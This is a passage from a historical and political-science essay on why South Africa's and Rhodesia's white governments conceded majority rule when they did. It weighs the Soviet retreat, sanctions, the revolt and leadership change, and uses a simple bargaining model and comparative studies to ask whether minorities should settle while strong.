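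The fighting also shows that the Cold War wound down unevenly. Communist forces in the region doubled after Gorbachev began looking for a way out, and for much of 1988 South Africa faced a more dangerous enemy than in 1986.

### The accords and Namibia's election

Crocker had spent most of the 1980s trying to arrange a South African withdrawal from Namibia in return for a Cuban withdrawal from Angola. He says it took about seven years to get the parties to accept linking the two withdrawals and another 15 months to agree on a timetable. South Africa wanted the Cubans to leave before it did anything, while Angola and Cuba called the link immoral.

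In the summer of 1988, Crocker's Cuban counterpart told him over a private lunch that Cuba wanted to "leave with honour" after helping Namibia gain independence. Crocker asked him to repeat this in front of the South Africans, but he refused because it would be a concession.

Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed the accords in New York on 22 December 1988. Cuban troops would leave Angola in stages, and Namibia would hold an election under a 1978 United Nations plan. The ANC's fighters also had to leave Angola, so the movement lost its main military camps. The South African government, whose fear of a Cuban attack had peaked within the past year or so, now had a timetable for the Cubans to leave and had seen Soviet diplomats help arrange it.

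Namibia then became something of a trial run for South Africa. It too had a white minority and a Soviet-armed liberation movement, SWAPO, which Pretoria had long called communist. The agreement nearly collapsed in April 1989, when SWAPO fighters crossed the border as the ceasefire began and South African-led forces fought them with the UN's consent. But it survived, and in November SWAPO won 57 per cent of the vote and 41 of the 72 seats in the assembly that would draft the constitution. Adopting a constitution required a two-thirds majority, so SWAPO had to bargain with other parties.

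Saunders (1992) argues in *Transition in Namibia 1989-1990* that understanding the context of South Africa's transition requires taking Namibia's into account. Pik Botha told British diplomats in January 1990 that the Namibian settlement had been a very important step towards creating the climate for negotiations in South Africa.

Namibia's election had shown de Klerk that a movement like SWAPO would compete for votes and accept a result that gave it less than full control. He could not yet know how SWAPO would govern, because Namibia became independent only on 21 March 1990, seven weeks after his speech. The stakes in Namibia were also much lower than in South Africa, because most white South Africans would have kept their homes, their jobs and their own government if it had gone badly.

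### Guelke and Daniel on the Berlin Wall

In January 1996 the *Journal of Contemporary African Studies* published an article by the political scientist Adrian Guelke on how the end of the Cold War had affected South Africa's transition, with a reply by Daniel. Daniel objected to explanations that treated the events of 1989 in Europe as decisive. He agreed that the Cold War mattered but argued that Washington and Pretoria's security officials had known for some time that it was over. In his view, the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 only sped up a change that had been under way for about three years.

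Daniel dates that change to the Reagan-Gorbachev summit at Reykjavik in October 1986. He claims that the Soviet Union gave up southern Africa to the United States there in return for American restraint in Eastern Europe, Nicaragua and Afghanistan. His second turning point is the battle of Cuito Cuanavale, which pushed P.W. Botha to let his diplomats negotiate over Angola and Namibia. He also says, without citing a document, that about 15 months after Reykjavik the National Intelligence Service was secretly circulating a draft speech very similar to the one de Klerk gave in 1990.

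The Reykjavik bargain is hard to believe because the United States went on arming rebels in Afghanistan and Nicaragua after the summit, and the Soviet Union supplied the Angolan offensive of 1987. Du Preez's thesis gives much the same account of the bargain, but Daniel supervised it, so it hardly counts as independent support.

Daniel's chronology does not depend on the bargain, though. Gorbachev had called for a political solution in southern Africa seven months before Reykjavik, and both Crocker and Tikhomirov saw the effects of the Soviet change in the Angolan talks of 1988. If Pretoria's leaders were watching Soviet behaviour in their own region, they could have seen that it had changed before the Berlin Wall fell.

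The fall of the Berlin Wall did help de Klerk persuade other whites. Daniel himself points out that de Klerk could now tell his critics that their side had won the Cold War and that the ANC had lost its main sponsor. Scarnecchia sees de Klerk's use of this political opening as the most tangible effect of late 1989, though he warns against treating events in Eastern Europe as the main cause of everything that followed in southern Africa. Saunders puts more weight on changes in the Soviet Union and thinks de Klerk would probably not have moved when he did without Gorbachev. Gorbachev's changes began well before 1989, so Saunders's view of their importance and Daniel's view of the Wall could both be right.

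### The bombs

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme can be used to check what its leaders said about the Soviet threat, because the programme was secret and de Klerk could not have been ending it to impress voters. Van Wyk and Möser reconstruct the programme's last years from archives and interviews. The government decided to build a small arsenal in 1978, after its first intervention in Angola had failed. By 1989 it had six bombs and was building a seventh.

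The South African government planned to use its nuclear weapons to alarm the United States into intervening if an enemy threatened South African territory. It did not plan to use them in war. It would first tell the Americans privately that it had the bomb. If that did not bring help, it would announce the fact publicly and perhaps carry out a test.

Dismantling the bombs made sense if the government no longer expected an attack of this kind. De Klerk ordered a review in September 1989, as soon as he became president. In November he told the agencies involved to end the programme, and in February 1990, the month he legalised the ANC, he gave the final order to dismantle the weapons. He later wrote that they had lost their purpose once the region's conflicts had ended. The review began before the Berlin Wall fell, which supports Daniel's view that the important change had come earlier.

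Officials had other motives. A foreign ministry memorandum of September 1988 argued that the bomb had deterred nobody, since ANC attacks and foreign boycotts had continued, and that it increased South Africa's isolation. In November 1989 a diplomat recorded that the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as soon as possible because of a possible ANC takeover. Barnard later said he had worried about the ANC inheriting the bombs, because Mandela was close to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. Waldo Stumpf, who helped to dismantle the bombs, said that de Klerk never gave this concern as a reason.

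De Klerk's decision to dismantle South Africa's nuclear bombs is good evidence that he no longer expected a Soviet-backed invasion. It is much weaker evidence that white officials had come to trust an ANC government, since some of them wanted to make sure that such a government would never have nuclear weapons.

De Klerk told Möser in 2017 that the changed situation had "robbed" possible opponents of their arguments for keeping South Africa's nuclear bombs. It probably weakened the arguments against negotiating too. If he already wanted to negotiate, the Soviet retreat may have mattered mainly because it left the generals with a poor case for stopping him.

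### Talks that began too early

The main objection is that officials first approached Mandela in 1985 and began formal secret talks with him in May 1988, 18 months before the Wall fell. The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe cannot have caused those contacts. Daniel's earlier starting point can account for the formal talks, but not for the first approaches, made when Gorbachev had only just taken office.

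The government risked little by talking to Mandela in secret while he was in prison, because it could deny the meetings or end them and keep him there. Legalising the ANC was far harder to reverse. Ministers who feared a Soviet-backed revolution might well have allowed the talks but refused to legalise the ANC, as happened under Botha. The Soviet retreat therefore helps to explain de Klerk's decision to legalise the ANC in February 1990, even if it had nothing to do with the first talks.

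Botha is still a problem for this explanation. He was president when South Africa signed the New York accords and when Soviet diplomats came to Pretoria, yet he kept the ANC banned. De Klerk took over in August 1989, about three months before the Berlin Wall fell, so it is hard to separate the effect of a new president from that of events in Europe.

### Why Rhodesia was different

The end of the Cold War cannot explain Rhodesia's decisions. Soviet and Cuban power in the region was growing in 1976, which led Kissinger to seek a settlement before Cuban troops could join another war. White Rhodesians accepted the final terms in December 1979, within days of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They knew the election could bring Mugabe, a declared Marxist, to power. They had no reason to think majority rule had become safer, and they gave way because they could not go on refusing it.

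## Which pressure explains when each government moved

It is easier to explain why white rule became hard to maintain than why each government gave way when it did. The revolt in South Africa's townships began more than five years before F.W. de Klerk legalised the ANC, and sanctions on Rhodesia began more than ten years before Ian Smith accepted majority rule. If a pressure explains the timing, it should have increased shortly before the government conceded, and the government should have held out while that pressure was weak or absent.

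This test can miss causes that work slowly, because it looks only at what changed shortly before each government moved. A pressure that built up over years may fail the test and still have made talks likely sooner or later, even if something else determined when they began.

### Five decisions compared

The table applies the test to five decisions, including one refusal.

| Decision | War or revolt | Sanctions and lost capital | South African pressure | End of the Cold War |
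|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia, September 1976: accepted majority rule in principle | Worse since 1975, but much the same as in March | Worse since Mozambique closed its border in March | Rose sharply in August and September | Absent; Cuban troops had arrived in Angola |
| Rhodesia, December 1979: accepted the final terms | Severe, with no relief after Muzorewa took office in June | Severe after a long slump, but no sudden change | Weak; South Africa was sending money and troops | Absent |
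| South Africa, August 1985: refused | Rising fast | Rose sharply two weeks earlier | Does not apply | Absent |
| South Africa, May 1988 to July 1989: held formal secret talks with Mandela but kept the ANC banned | Lower, under emergency rule | High, with little change since 1986 | Does not apply | Soviet retreat well under way |
| South Africa, February 1990: legalised the ANC | Lower than in 1985 | High, with a threat of more | Does not apply | Communist governments had just fallen in Eastern Europe |

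Rhodesia in 1976 is the clearest case of South African pressure determining when a government moved. Smith refused majority rule while John Vorster declined to press him, accepted it days after Vorster threatened to end South African support, and rejected the next British plan after Vorster lost interest. The war and the closed border made the threat effective, but neither had changed much since the spring.

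No pressure explains the timing of the 1979 negotiations as clearly. The war fits best, although it did not suddenly get worse before the Lancaster House conference. The more recent change was the failure of the internal settlement under Bishop Muzorewa, which left white leaders with no easier deal to hope for.

In South Africa, the revolt and the loss of foreign capital were both acute in August 1985, when P.W. Botha refused to give way. The revolt was weaker by the time de Klerk gave way in February 1990. The Soviet retreat fits the timing better, but Botha kept the ANC banned through most of it.

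### Botha's refusal in August 1985

On 31 July 1985 an American bank decided to stop renewing its loans to South Africa. Two days later Botha met 33 ministers and deputy ministers in a former observatory in Pretoria to discuss what to offer black South Africans. Historians had to rely on the memories of those present until 2019, when Fanie Cloete, a former government constitutional planner, found a 133-page transcript of the meeting, which Botha had secretly taped.

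Giliomee's *Return to the Rubicon* describes how Botha opened the meeting with his ministers by ruling out one man, one vote, a unitary state, a federation and a separate chamber of parliament for black people. He was willing to consider a confederation, a loose association of separate states. He also told ministers that only twenty to thirty districts were under emergency rule, when the number was 38. Each minister then spoke once, in order of seniority, and there was no real debate.

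Officials drafted a speech for P. W. Botha to give in Durban on 15 August, offering to negotiate with black leaders about their part in government at every level. Pik Botha, the foreign minister, told Western diplomats to expect something important. On 10 August a newspaper predicted "power-sharing", the term over which the right wing had left the National Party in 1982. That day P. W. Botha told Chris Heunis, the minister responsible for the constitution, that he would not give the speech. In Durban he said he would not lead whites "on a road to abdication and suicide", and he refused to free Nelson Mandela unless Mandela renounced violence.

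One explanation, given in Daily Maverick's *The Rubicon not crossed* (2026), is a stroke that Botha had kept secret. Pieter de Lange, a former head of the Broederbond, noticed in mid-1985 that Botha had changed, and said that afterwards "the old guy hit the brakes". But sources disagree about when the stroke happened, which is a problem for this account. Giliomee's *Great expectations* (2008) puts it in 1982 or 1983 and reports that Botha went on working effectively, while the Mail & Guardian implies early 1985.

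*Resolving P.W. Botha's 1985 Rubicon riddle* (Cloete, 2021) concludes from the transcript and from letters between Botha and his ministers that neither Botha nor his government had ever planned a breakthrough. This is more convincing, because the limits Botha set on 2 August were much the same as those in his speech. He may have wavered in between, since he wrote to the British and German leaders that he was seriously considering "breakthrough" proposals. But even the rejected draft did not offer majority rule, and Mandela's release was not yet a priority for Heunis's department. Even if Botha had read out the draft word for word, he would have conceded far less than de Klerk did in 1990.

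Botha also had political reasons to refuse. In a 1987 poll that Giliomee cites, 3 per cent of Afrikaners and 11 per cent of English-speaking whites wanted a single parliament under majority control. Magnus Malan, the defence minister, recalled people around him saying that voters would need at least five years to accept some of the ideas discussed at the observatory. Malan also thought the ANC would have turned down talks in the mid-1980s, because it was gaining strength and had Soviet support.

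The revolt may have delayed a concession. Giliomee writes that National Party leaders came to see negotiating with the ANC as an option only late in the decade, once they had largely crushed the uprising. Niël Barnard, the head of the National Intelligence Service, told John Carlin, in *Dr. Neil Barnard*, that Botha wanted to stabilise the country before looking for a political solution. A leader who thinks this way will resist hardest when pressure is greatest, and may concede after it eases if he expects it to return.

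### The secret talks with Mandela

In November 1985, three months after the Durban speech, Botha's government began secret contacts with Mandela. Kobie Coetsee, the justice minister, held the early meetings and was also having Mandela's prison conversations bugged. According to The Conversation's *Book reveals new surprising nuggets about Nelson Mandela's last years in jail*, he seems to have used what he learned to help steer the government towards negotiation.

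In May 1988 Botha ordered more formal talks and put Barnard in charge of a team of four officials. Barnard warned him that negotiating with Mandela would inevitably end in majority rule with Mandela as president. Giliomee, in *Margaret Thatcher, Niel Barnard, and the end of apartheid*, gives Botha's irritated answer: "I understand it very well. You don't have to preach to me." Barnard's memoir is the only source for this exchange. If it is accurate, Botha authorised the talks knowing where they might lead.

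The team first met Mandela in an office at Pollsmoor prison, where he arrived in overalls and boots. Barnard thought it wrong to discuss the country's future with a man dressed like that, so the officials found him better clothes and moved the meetings to the prisons commissioner's house. Botha had asked Barnard to find out whether the ANC wanted a peaceful settlement and what Mandela thought about communism and violence. By July 1989 the team and Mandela had talked for nearly 200 hours.

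Botha kept the talks from his cabinet and from the State Security Council, the committee of ministers, generals and officials that dominated security policy. Barnard had advised secrecy because he expected some ministers to leak. Botha also knew about the separate meetings in England between the ANC and Afrikaner academics. The Sowetan's *Secret talks that led apartheid state, Struggle stalwarts to table* (2021) quotes notes from February 1988 by Michael Young, who organised those meetings. He recorded that one of the academics had briefed Botha, and that Botha and Barnard wanted the dialogue to continue.

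Botha finally received Mandela at his Cape Town office on 5 July 1989. They talked politely about family and history until Mandela asked for the release of Walter Sisulu, another ANC leader who had been in prison since the 1960s. By Barnard's account, Botha replied that they should help him. On the drive back, Barnard told Mandela that the release could not happen quickly because the State Security Council would not agree. The council had blocked Sisulu's release earlier that year, as the Mail & Guardian reported at the time.

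Pressure moved Botha only as far as secret exploratory talks. He never dropped his demand that the ANC renounce violence before formal negotiations, and the ANC was still illegal when he left office.

### The change of leader in 1989

After a stroke in January 1989, Botha gave up the party leadership but stayed on as president, an unfamiliar division of power. Heunis acted for him while he recovered. De Klerk won the leadership, though the finance minister, Barend du Plessis, was a stronger rival than expected. The Mail & Guardian reported that most National Party members of parliament soon wanted de Klerk to run the country as well. Botha, however, went back to work two weeks earlier than planned.

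His cabinet forced him out that August. Giliomee dates this to 25 August, which must be too late. The contents list of SAIIA's *Southern Africa Record Number 56* (2023) includes letters of 14 and 15 August about a visit to Zambia by "Acting State President de Klerk". De Klerk became president in his own right after the election of 6 September. His party won 48 per cent of the vote, and the Conservative Party, which opposed any retreat from apartheid, won 31 per cent.

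Nothing in de Klerk's record suggested what he would do next. Hamill (2020) calls him the most conservative of the four candidates for the party leadership and cannot clearly link him to any reform in his 11 years as a minister. He had opposed admitting black students to white universities, and in the 1989 campaign he attacked the liberal Democratic Party for wanting to negotiate with the ANC.

But within weeks of taking over, de Klerk allowed large protest marches despite objections from security officials. In October he freed Sisulu and seven other prisoners. He also returned many powers to the cabinet from the State Security Council, which had earlier blocked Sisulu's release.

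### The speech of 2 February 1990

De Klerk made his speech at the opening of parliament, his first major opportunity as president to set out a programme. In 35 minutes he legalised the ANC, the Communist Party and the Pan-Africanist Congress, a smaller liberation movement. He promised to release Mandela without conditions, repeal the apartheid laws and begin negotiations on a new constitution. He did not require the ANC to give up its armed struggle first. The Conversation (2020) mistakenly lists the end of the state of emergency among the announcements, but the ANC complained in its response that the emergency was continuing.

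Few people expected de Klerk's speech to go so far. The day before, the Financial Times correspondent wrote that it would probably disappoint anyone hoping for the ANC's legalisation. The Foreign Office also prepared for steps "modest compared with media expectations", according to a letter of 1 February in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Ministerial Private Office files* (2017). On the same day, de Klerk assured the British ambassador that he would announce "major steps". These observers knew about the revolt, the sanctions and the fall of the Berlin Wall. If those pressures had determined the decision, more of them should have predicted it.

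De Klerk may not have planned to announce everything at once. Shortly before the speech, a National Party source told the Mail & Guardian that De Klerk wanted to spread the changes over six months to a year. Mandela insisted that his release could not be an isolated event. Hamill describes later writers who similarly think the government legalised the ANC at the same time because Mandela wanted an organisation to return to. De Klerk said he chose a single announcement to win goodwill abroad. Both accounts could be true, but if the first is, Mandela helped decide how much the government conceded that day.

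### What leadership added to the pressure

The change of leader does very well on the test applied to the four pressures. Botha stayed in office from 1985 to 1989 without legalising the ANC, and his successor, de Klerk, legalised it within six months of taking over. As far as anyone knows, sanctions and riots did not cause Botha's stroke, so his departure comes fairly close to an experiment in which only the leader changes. The comparison is imperfect because communist governments fell in Eastern Europe during the same six months. But de Klerk had allowed the marches and freed Sisulu before the Berlin Wall came down, so his policy already differed from Botha's.

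Barnard disagrees. He told Carlin that Botha had made the tough decisions and that crediting de Klerk was fundamentally wrong. Giliomee partly supports him, arguing that Botha had accepted the idea of negotiating with the ANC by the end of 1988 and was the only leader who could have won over his cabinet and members of parliament. Hamill thinks Botha would never have followed the talks through, because he disliked African nationalism, feared the ANC's popularity, believed the security forces could hold on, and did not want to give the Conservatives an issue to campaign on.

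Hamill's view fits Botha's behaviour better. Botha stayed in office for more than a year after the formal talks began but did not legalise the ANC. Giliomee's claim about Botha's authority may hold for 1988, but by early 1989 most of his party's members of parliament wanted him to leave office. Barnard is right that Botha's talks mattered, because they gave de Klerk evidence that Mandela was willing to negotiate, which de Klerk would otherwise have had to gather himself.

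It is harder to say how much depended on de Klerk in particular. He was the most conservative of the four candidates to succeed Botha, and he still legalised the ANC, so one of the others might well have done the same. In that case Botha's departure mattered more than the choice of successor. But Hamill argues that de Klerk's conservative reputation helped, because whites trusted him to protect their interests and might have rejected the same policy from a liberal.

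Leadership explains much less in Rhodesia. A change of leader cannot explain the 1976 decision, because Smith was prime minister both when he said "never" and when he gave way six months later.

### Pressures that built up and events that fixed the date

The whites' falling share of the population, the weak economy and the lack of black partners with a real following made negotiation in South Africa likely sooner or later. Barnard says that in 1982 or 1983, before the revolt and the debt crisis, he was already urging Botha to seek a negotiated settlement. But no one could have worked out from those three pressures when negotiations would happen.

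The debt crisis of 1985 led South African ministers to meet within two days, but they did not agree to majority rule. A sudden shock can therefore force a government to make a decision without determining the outcome. In 1976 Vorster could determine both when Smith decided and what he decided, because he set the deadline and told Smith which answer he would accept.

P. W. Botha's stroke, the events in Eastern Europe and the parliamentary calendar determined when the South African government moved in 1989 and 1990. Sanctions were still a concern. In March 1989 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, warned Pik Botha, the South African foreign minister, that she would find it harder to resist further sanctions if Mandela stayed in prison. A British adviser back from South Africa in January 1990 reported that "the key issues are perceived to be economic". Economic pressure therefore gave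 de Klerk a reason to act, but it does not explain why he acted in February 1990.

### Minutes, memoirs and economic estimates

The observatory transcript shows why records from the time deserve more weight than memories. In it, Botha opens the meeting and sets its limits. Giliomee, writing in 2008 from interviews, believed that Botha had kept quiet, and the Mail & Guardian suggested that Botha was following his doctor's orders. Giliomee has since acknowledged that, without the transcript, he and other scholars inevitably got some things wrong.

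The ministers feared Botha's temper and did not argue with him, so even the word-for-word transcript is better evidence of what they dared to say than of what they thought. There is no such record of the meeting between Botha and Mandela, because Barnard had the recording destroyed. The South African History Archive's *PW Botha and the Mandela tapes* lists Barnard's minutes, Botha's account and a transcript of Barnard and Botha discussing the destruction.

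Memoirs are most useful when their writers admit something awkward or when another source confirms them. Young's notes from 1988, for example, support Barnard's claim that Botha backed the contacts with the ANC. On other points the writers are defending themselves. Barnard says that the army, unlike his own service, missed the need for a political settlement, while Politicsweb's *Tying Mandela's Shoelaces* replies that the army had accepted this need early on. De Klerk wrote that the observatory meeting had ended the policy of "grand apartheid", but in the transcript he supports separate councils for black people outside the homelands.

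Economists have less reason to flatter any politician, but their estimates are poor evidence of why a government moved when it did. If sanctions slowed South Africa's growth, they did so in the years when the government refused to negotiate as well as in the year when it gave way. The estimates can show that holding out was expensive, but not that ministers had the cost in mind at a particular meeting.

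### Records that would settle the disagreements

Historians still disagree about whether Botha would eventually have legalised the ANC, and about how much the Soviet collapse influenced de Klerk compared with the fear of more sanctions. The cabinet minutes from September 1989 to January 1990 are the obvious place to look for evidence of de Klerk's motives. They would support the economic explanation if ministers mostly discussed debt repayments and Thatcher's warnings, and the Cold War explanation if they mostly discussed the ANC's loss of Soviet support. According to the Mail & Guardian, South Africa's 1996 archives law makes documents available automatically after 20 years, so these minutes have been due for release since about 2010.

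The State Security Council's papers could show whether the generals had changed their minds before de Klerk reduced their power. One of them, *Study piece 1/89* (1989) in the South African History Archive, is a strategic assessment of the ANC since 1985. If the council read there that the ANC was losing its foreign backing, de Klerk would have had less resistance to overcome. For Rhodesia, the council's papers from late 1979 might show whether Botha ever threatened to stop paying for Muzorewa's war. If he did, the final settlement would look much more like the concession of 1976.

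These papers probably contain little about the talks with Mandela, because Botha kept the talks secret from both the cabinet and the council. The files of the National Intelligence Service would be more useful, if they survive. Barnard also recorded an interview about the talks in 1998 with Mandela's biographer Anthony Sampson. The Bodleian Library in Oxford holds Sampson's tape, *Barnard Feb '89 (1) + (2)* (1998), but lists it as closed to readers.

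## The view that a minority should settle while it is still strong

In *The road to 2 February 1990* (2020), F.W. de Klerk explained why he had legalised the ANC when he did, thirty years earlier. If whites had not settled soon after the Soviet collapse, he wrote, the balance of forces would have shifted against them "inexorably - and quite quickly". Every year they would have been less able to protect their core interests, as he thought had happened to Ian Smith in Rhodesia.

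De Klerk had reason to present 1990 as a well-timed bargain, because he first published the article in Afrikaans and its readers would have included people who thought he had given too much away. He also wrote there that the government acted overwhelmingly from a conviction that apartheid was unjust, and that neither the ANC nor sanctions had forced it to act. A leader can give up power for moral reasons and still choose the moment that suits his own side.

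In 2002 he admitted that he could have stayed in power for at least ten more years. That is also compatible with his claim about timing, because a government able to hold on for a decade may still get steadily worse terms the longer it waits.

### The bargain in numbers

Suppose a minority and a majority are disputing a prize worth 100, which stands for the land, offices and income that come with controlling the country. If they fight today, the minority can expect to win 70 and the majority 30, but each side will lose 10 in the fighting. The minority's outside option, meaning what it can expect to get by fighting instead of settling, is therefore 60, and the majority's is 20.

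These add up to 80, so if the two sides settle without fighting, they have a surplus of 20 to share. If they split it equally, the minority gets 70 and the majority gets 30.

Some years later the minority has fewer soldiers and less money, and it could win only 40 by fighting.

| | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| What the minority would win by fighting | 70 | 40 |
| Minority's outside option, after the cost of the fight | 60 | 30 |
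| Majority's outside option, after the cost of the fight | 20 | 50 |
| Surplus from settling | 20 | 20 |
| Minority's share of the settlement | **70** | **40** |
| Majority's share of the settlement | 30 | 60 |

The minority loses 30 by waiting, even though nobody has defeated it and it could still put up a serious fight.

More generally, if the minority would win a share p of the prize and a fight costs each side c, its outside option is 100p − c. The surplus is 2c, and half of that is c, so the minority gets

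(100p − c) + c = 100p

The minority's terms follow its strength exactly only when a fight would bring both sides equal losses, which then cancel out. If the minority's losses would be 20 and the majority's 10, the minority's outside option today falls to 50, the surplus rises to 30, and the minority gets 65. Sanctions and emigration can therefore worsen a minority's terms even while its army is as strong as ever.

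### When the argument works

The case for settling early assumes that the minority's power is falling. If it expected better terms later, it should wait. White South Africans had good reason to expect a long decline, because their share of the population had been shrinking since about 1960. But a government's position can improve over a few years, as P.W. Botha's did between August 1985 and the end of 1986. Niël Barnard's advice to negotiate while the ANC was weak also assumed that good times to negotiate come and go. A minority in long-term decline may therefore do better by waiting for such a time than by settling at once.

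If the decline was so predictable, why did whites not settle in 1960, when they were stronger? De Klerk's account of their fears in the 1980s partly explains it. They expected to lose the right to govern themselves, and they thought an elected government might bring tyranny and economic collapse, or a communist takeover. By the middle of the decade, he writes, Africa had seen more than 80 coups. People with these fears would not have valued a settlement at 70, whatever it promised.

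On his account, white strength declined slowly, while the danger of conceding fell quickly at the end of the 1980s. The best time to settle was after that danger had fallen but before whites had lost much more strength. This fits the decision to negotiate in 1990 better than a rule of settling as early as possible.

Both sides also have to agree roughly on how strong the minority is. If the majority wrongly believes that the minority would win only 45 today, it expects to win 55 itself, minus the 10 it would lose by fighting, and will not accept less than 45. The minority will not accept less than 60. These demands add up to 105 out of 100, so the two sides cannot make a deal. The minority may have no way to prove its strength except by fighting.

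Even if both sides judge the present correctly, the majority may prefer to wait. In the example, it gets 30 by settling today and 60 by settling later. It will settle today only if its losses from waiting would exceed the extra 30, perhaps because the minority would attack at once or because the majority's people would suffer badly in the meantime.

A strong minority gets good terms only if its opponent also has a reason to settle soon. Rhodesia's guerrilla leaders preferred to wait in 1976, whereas the ANC was more eager to settle in 1990 because its armed struggle had stalled and its Soviet support was ending.

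Finally, the deal has to last. If the majority can reopen it after taking control of the army, the minority may end up with 40 or less.

### Ruling parties that conceded in Asia

The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong (2013) studied governments that gave up authoritarian rule while they were strong. Their paper *The Strength to Concede* compares three Asian ruling parties that had allowed free elections: the Kuomintang in Taiwan and the governing parties of South Korea and Indonesia. They argue that such parties mainly want to go on ruling, and that democracy requires them to hold fair elections but does not require them to lose.

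Slater and Wong think a party is most likely to concede in this way when it has a strong organisation and ample resources, has suffered setbacks that show its dominance has passed its peak, and is looking for new ways to justify its rule. In The American Prospect (2012), they wrote that the three parties could have resisted but had "conceded democracy without conceding power".

Taiwan is the clearest example offered for this view. The Kuomintang faced demands for reform, a growing Taiwanese nationalist opposition and the end of the Cold War. According to Inside Story, it lifted martial law and introduced contested elections. It then kept winning elections for years.

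These conditions partly fit South Africa. The National Party controlled a powerful state, the revolt and the debt crisis had shown that its power was past its peak, and it had been looking for a new justification for its rule since at least 1983. But the Asian parties conceded because they expected to win elections, which no white party in South Africa or Rhodesia could expect to do under majority rule.

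Michael Miller, a political scientist quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), makes a related argument. He thinks leaders are most likely to accept democracy when it will change the distribution of power least, either because they are already weak or because they expect to be strong afterwards. White Rhodesians and South Africans faced about as large a change as democracy can bring.

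De Klerk tried to preserve white influence by sharing power with the ANC, and white Rhodesians tried to preserve theirs by backing Bishop Muzorewa. The whites who relied on Muzorewa misjudged his prospects, whereas the Kuomintang judged its own correctly. Confidence about the future makes it easier to concede, but it benefits those who concede only if it is justified.

Slater and Wong do not claim that strength always leads to democracy. They also discuss three strong governments, those of China, Malaysia and Singapore, that had not conceded by 2013. In their 2022 book, *From Development to Democracy*, which extends the argument, they write that whether strong governments concede depends on whether their rulers feel confident of both victory and stability. According to a review of the book, they see authoritarian strength as necessary for this kind of transition but not sufficient.

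The comparison is better evidence that strong rulers sometimes concede than that they gain by conceding early. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the Kuomintang if it had waited another ten years. With its money and organisation, it might have done well in free elections whenever it held them.

### Constitutions that outgoing rulers wrote

A minority that cannot win elections has to protect itself through the rules the winners govern under. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018) describes how outgoing rulers do this. They may choose an electoral system that gives their supporters extra seats, bar prosecutions for past acts, guarantee private property, or require a very large majority for any constitutional change. Myanmar's army gave itself a quarter of the seats in parliament, just enough to block constitutional changes.

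Chile is one of the main examples for this view. General Augusto Pinochet left the presidency in 1990 under a constitution written during his dictatorship. That constitution provided for appointed senators and an electoral system that favoured his allies, and it let the armed forces choose their own commander.

To find out how common this is, Albertus and Menaldo checked how many of 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006 began under a constitution that a dictatorship had adopted. Eighty did (66 per cent), although 26 of those new democracies later scrapped it. The share depends on what one counts as a transition. Fearon and Francois, in *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, use a different list of regimes and find such constitutions in 37 of 77 transitions (48 per cent) between 1946 and 2004.

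Albertus and Menaldo then asked what the outgoing elites gained. They used data on up to 151 countries from 1950 to 2006, and controlled for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year. In democracies that had inherited a dictatorship's constitution, government spending was lower than in democracies with their own constitutions by about 1.8 per cent of national income, social spending by 0.5 per cent, and revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and capital gains by 0.6 per cent. Rich people who feared that voters would tax them heavily therefore gained something of value, though the effects on tax and social spending were modest.

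An earlier study, *Gaming Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2013), comes closer to testing the claim about strength. It used data from 1972 to 2008 and found that democracy led to more redistribution only where elites had been politically weak during the transition, for example because they faced a revolution. Where elites had been strong, democracy did not cost them much of their wealth.

They also looked at what happened to the rulers themselves. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, examined the last leader before each of 113 transitions between 1875 and 2004, and recorded whether he was exiled, imprisoned or killed within a year of leaving office. This happened to 5 of the 54 leaders whose countries kept a dictatorship's constitution, or 9 per cent, and to 14 of the other 59, or 24 per cent. (The article gives 4 and 12 per cent, but these are shares of all 113 leaders.)

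A leader strong enough to impose a constitution might have escaped punishment without one. Albertus and Menaldo tried to account for this by using only the differences between constitutions that they could predict from how capable the state and its legislature had been beforehand. This does not fully solve the problem, because a capable state can also protect a former ruler in other ways. The claim that stronger elites leave on better terms depends less on whether the constitution or the strength behind it protected them.

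Timing is a bigger difficulty. The three studies compare countries with one another, or a country before and after its transition, but not the terms one elite could have got in one year with those it could have got five years later. They make it likely that a weakening minority would have lost by waiting, but they cannot show this for any particular minority.

The list of 122 transitions leaves out South Africa and Zimbabwe, probably because Albertus and Menaldo count a country as democratic only if the ruling party sometimes loses power. Each country had kept the same ruling party since majority rule. The statistics therefore cover neither white minority, and most of the elites they do cover were generals, landowners or party leaders who did not belong to a small racial group.

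Albertus and Menaldo still treat South Africa as an example of their argument, and their 2018 book opens with it. In their view the outgoing government was "largely in the driver's seat" during the transition. They cite the agreement to share power with the National Party for five years, and the protection of white soldiers, police and civil servants from dismissal. They also point out that inequality was higher after two decades of ANC rule than at the end of apartheid. The first two are good evidence that whites bargained successfully. Inequality is weaker evidence, since they partly blame it on corruption and a new black elite guarding its own wealth.

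### Why strong minorities wait

One reason more minorities do not settle while they are strong is that many leaders do not think they are losing. Robin Renwick, the British ambassador in South Africa from 1987 to 1991 according to Daily Maverick, warned Botha that Mandela's death in prison would set off violence on a scale he had never seen. In TimesLIVE's *What Margaret Thatcher's man has to say about SA then and now* (2018), Renwick recalls that Botha said he would crush it.

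A government at the height of its power has little evidence that it will decline, because it keeps winning. The rulers Slater and Wong studied conceded only after serious setbacks, but when a setback convinces a government that it is declining, its opponents can also see that they may soon get better terms. The time between the first clear signs of decline and the loss of real bargaining power may therefore be short.

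A leader can also see the decline coming and still fear the first step. Renwick thinks both Botha and de Klerk knew that the government would lose control of events once it released Mandela. Botha intended to keep him in prison until he was close to death, but de Klerk released him anyway. Albertus and Menaldo write more generally that the first moves towards democracy may encourage the opposition to demand more than the rulers will accept, and that lower-ranking members of the regime may stage a coup to stop the process.

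In the example, the minority can settle for 70 only if its position is still worth 70 when the talks end. If opening talks encourages the majority and divides the army, the minority might get only 50 by the time the two sides sign. A leader who foresees this is choosing between 50 now and 40 later. He gains much less by moving early than he would if the minority's position held at 70, and he takes an immediate risk of losing office.

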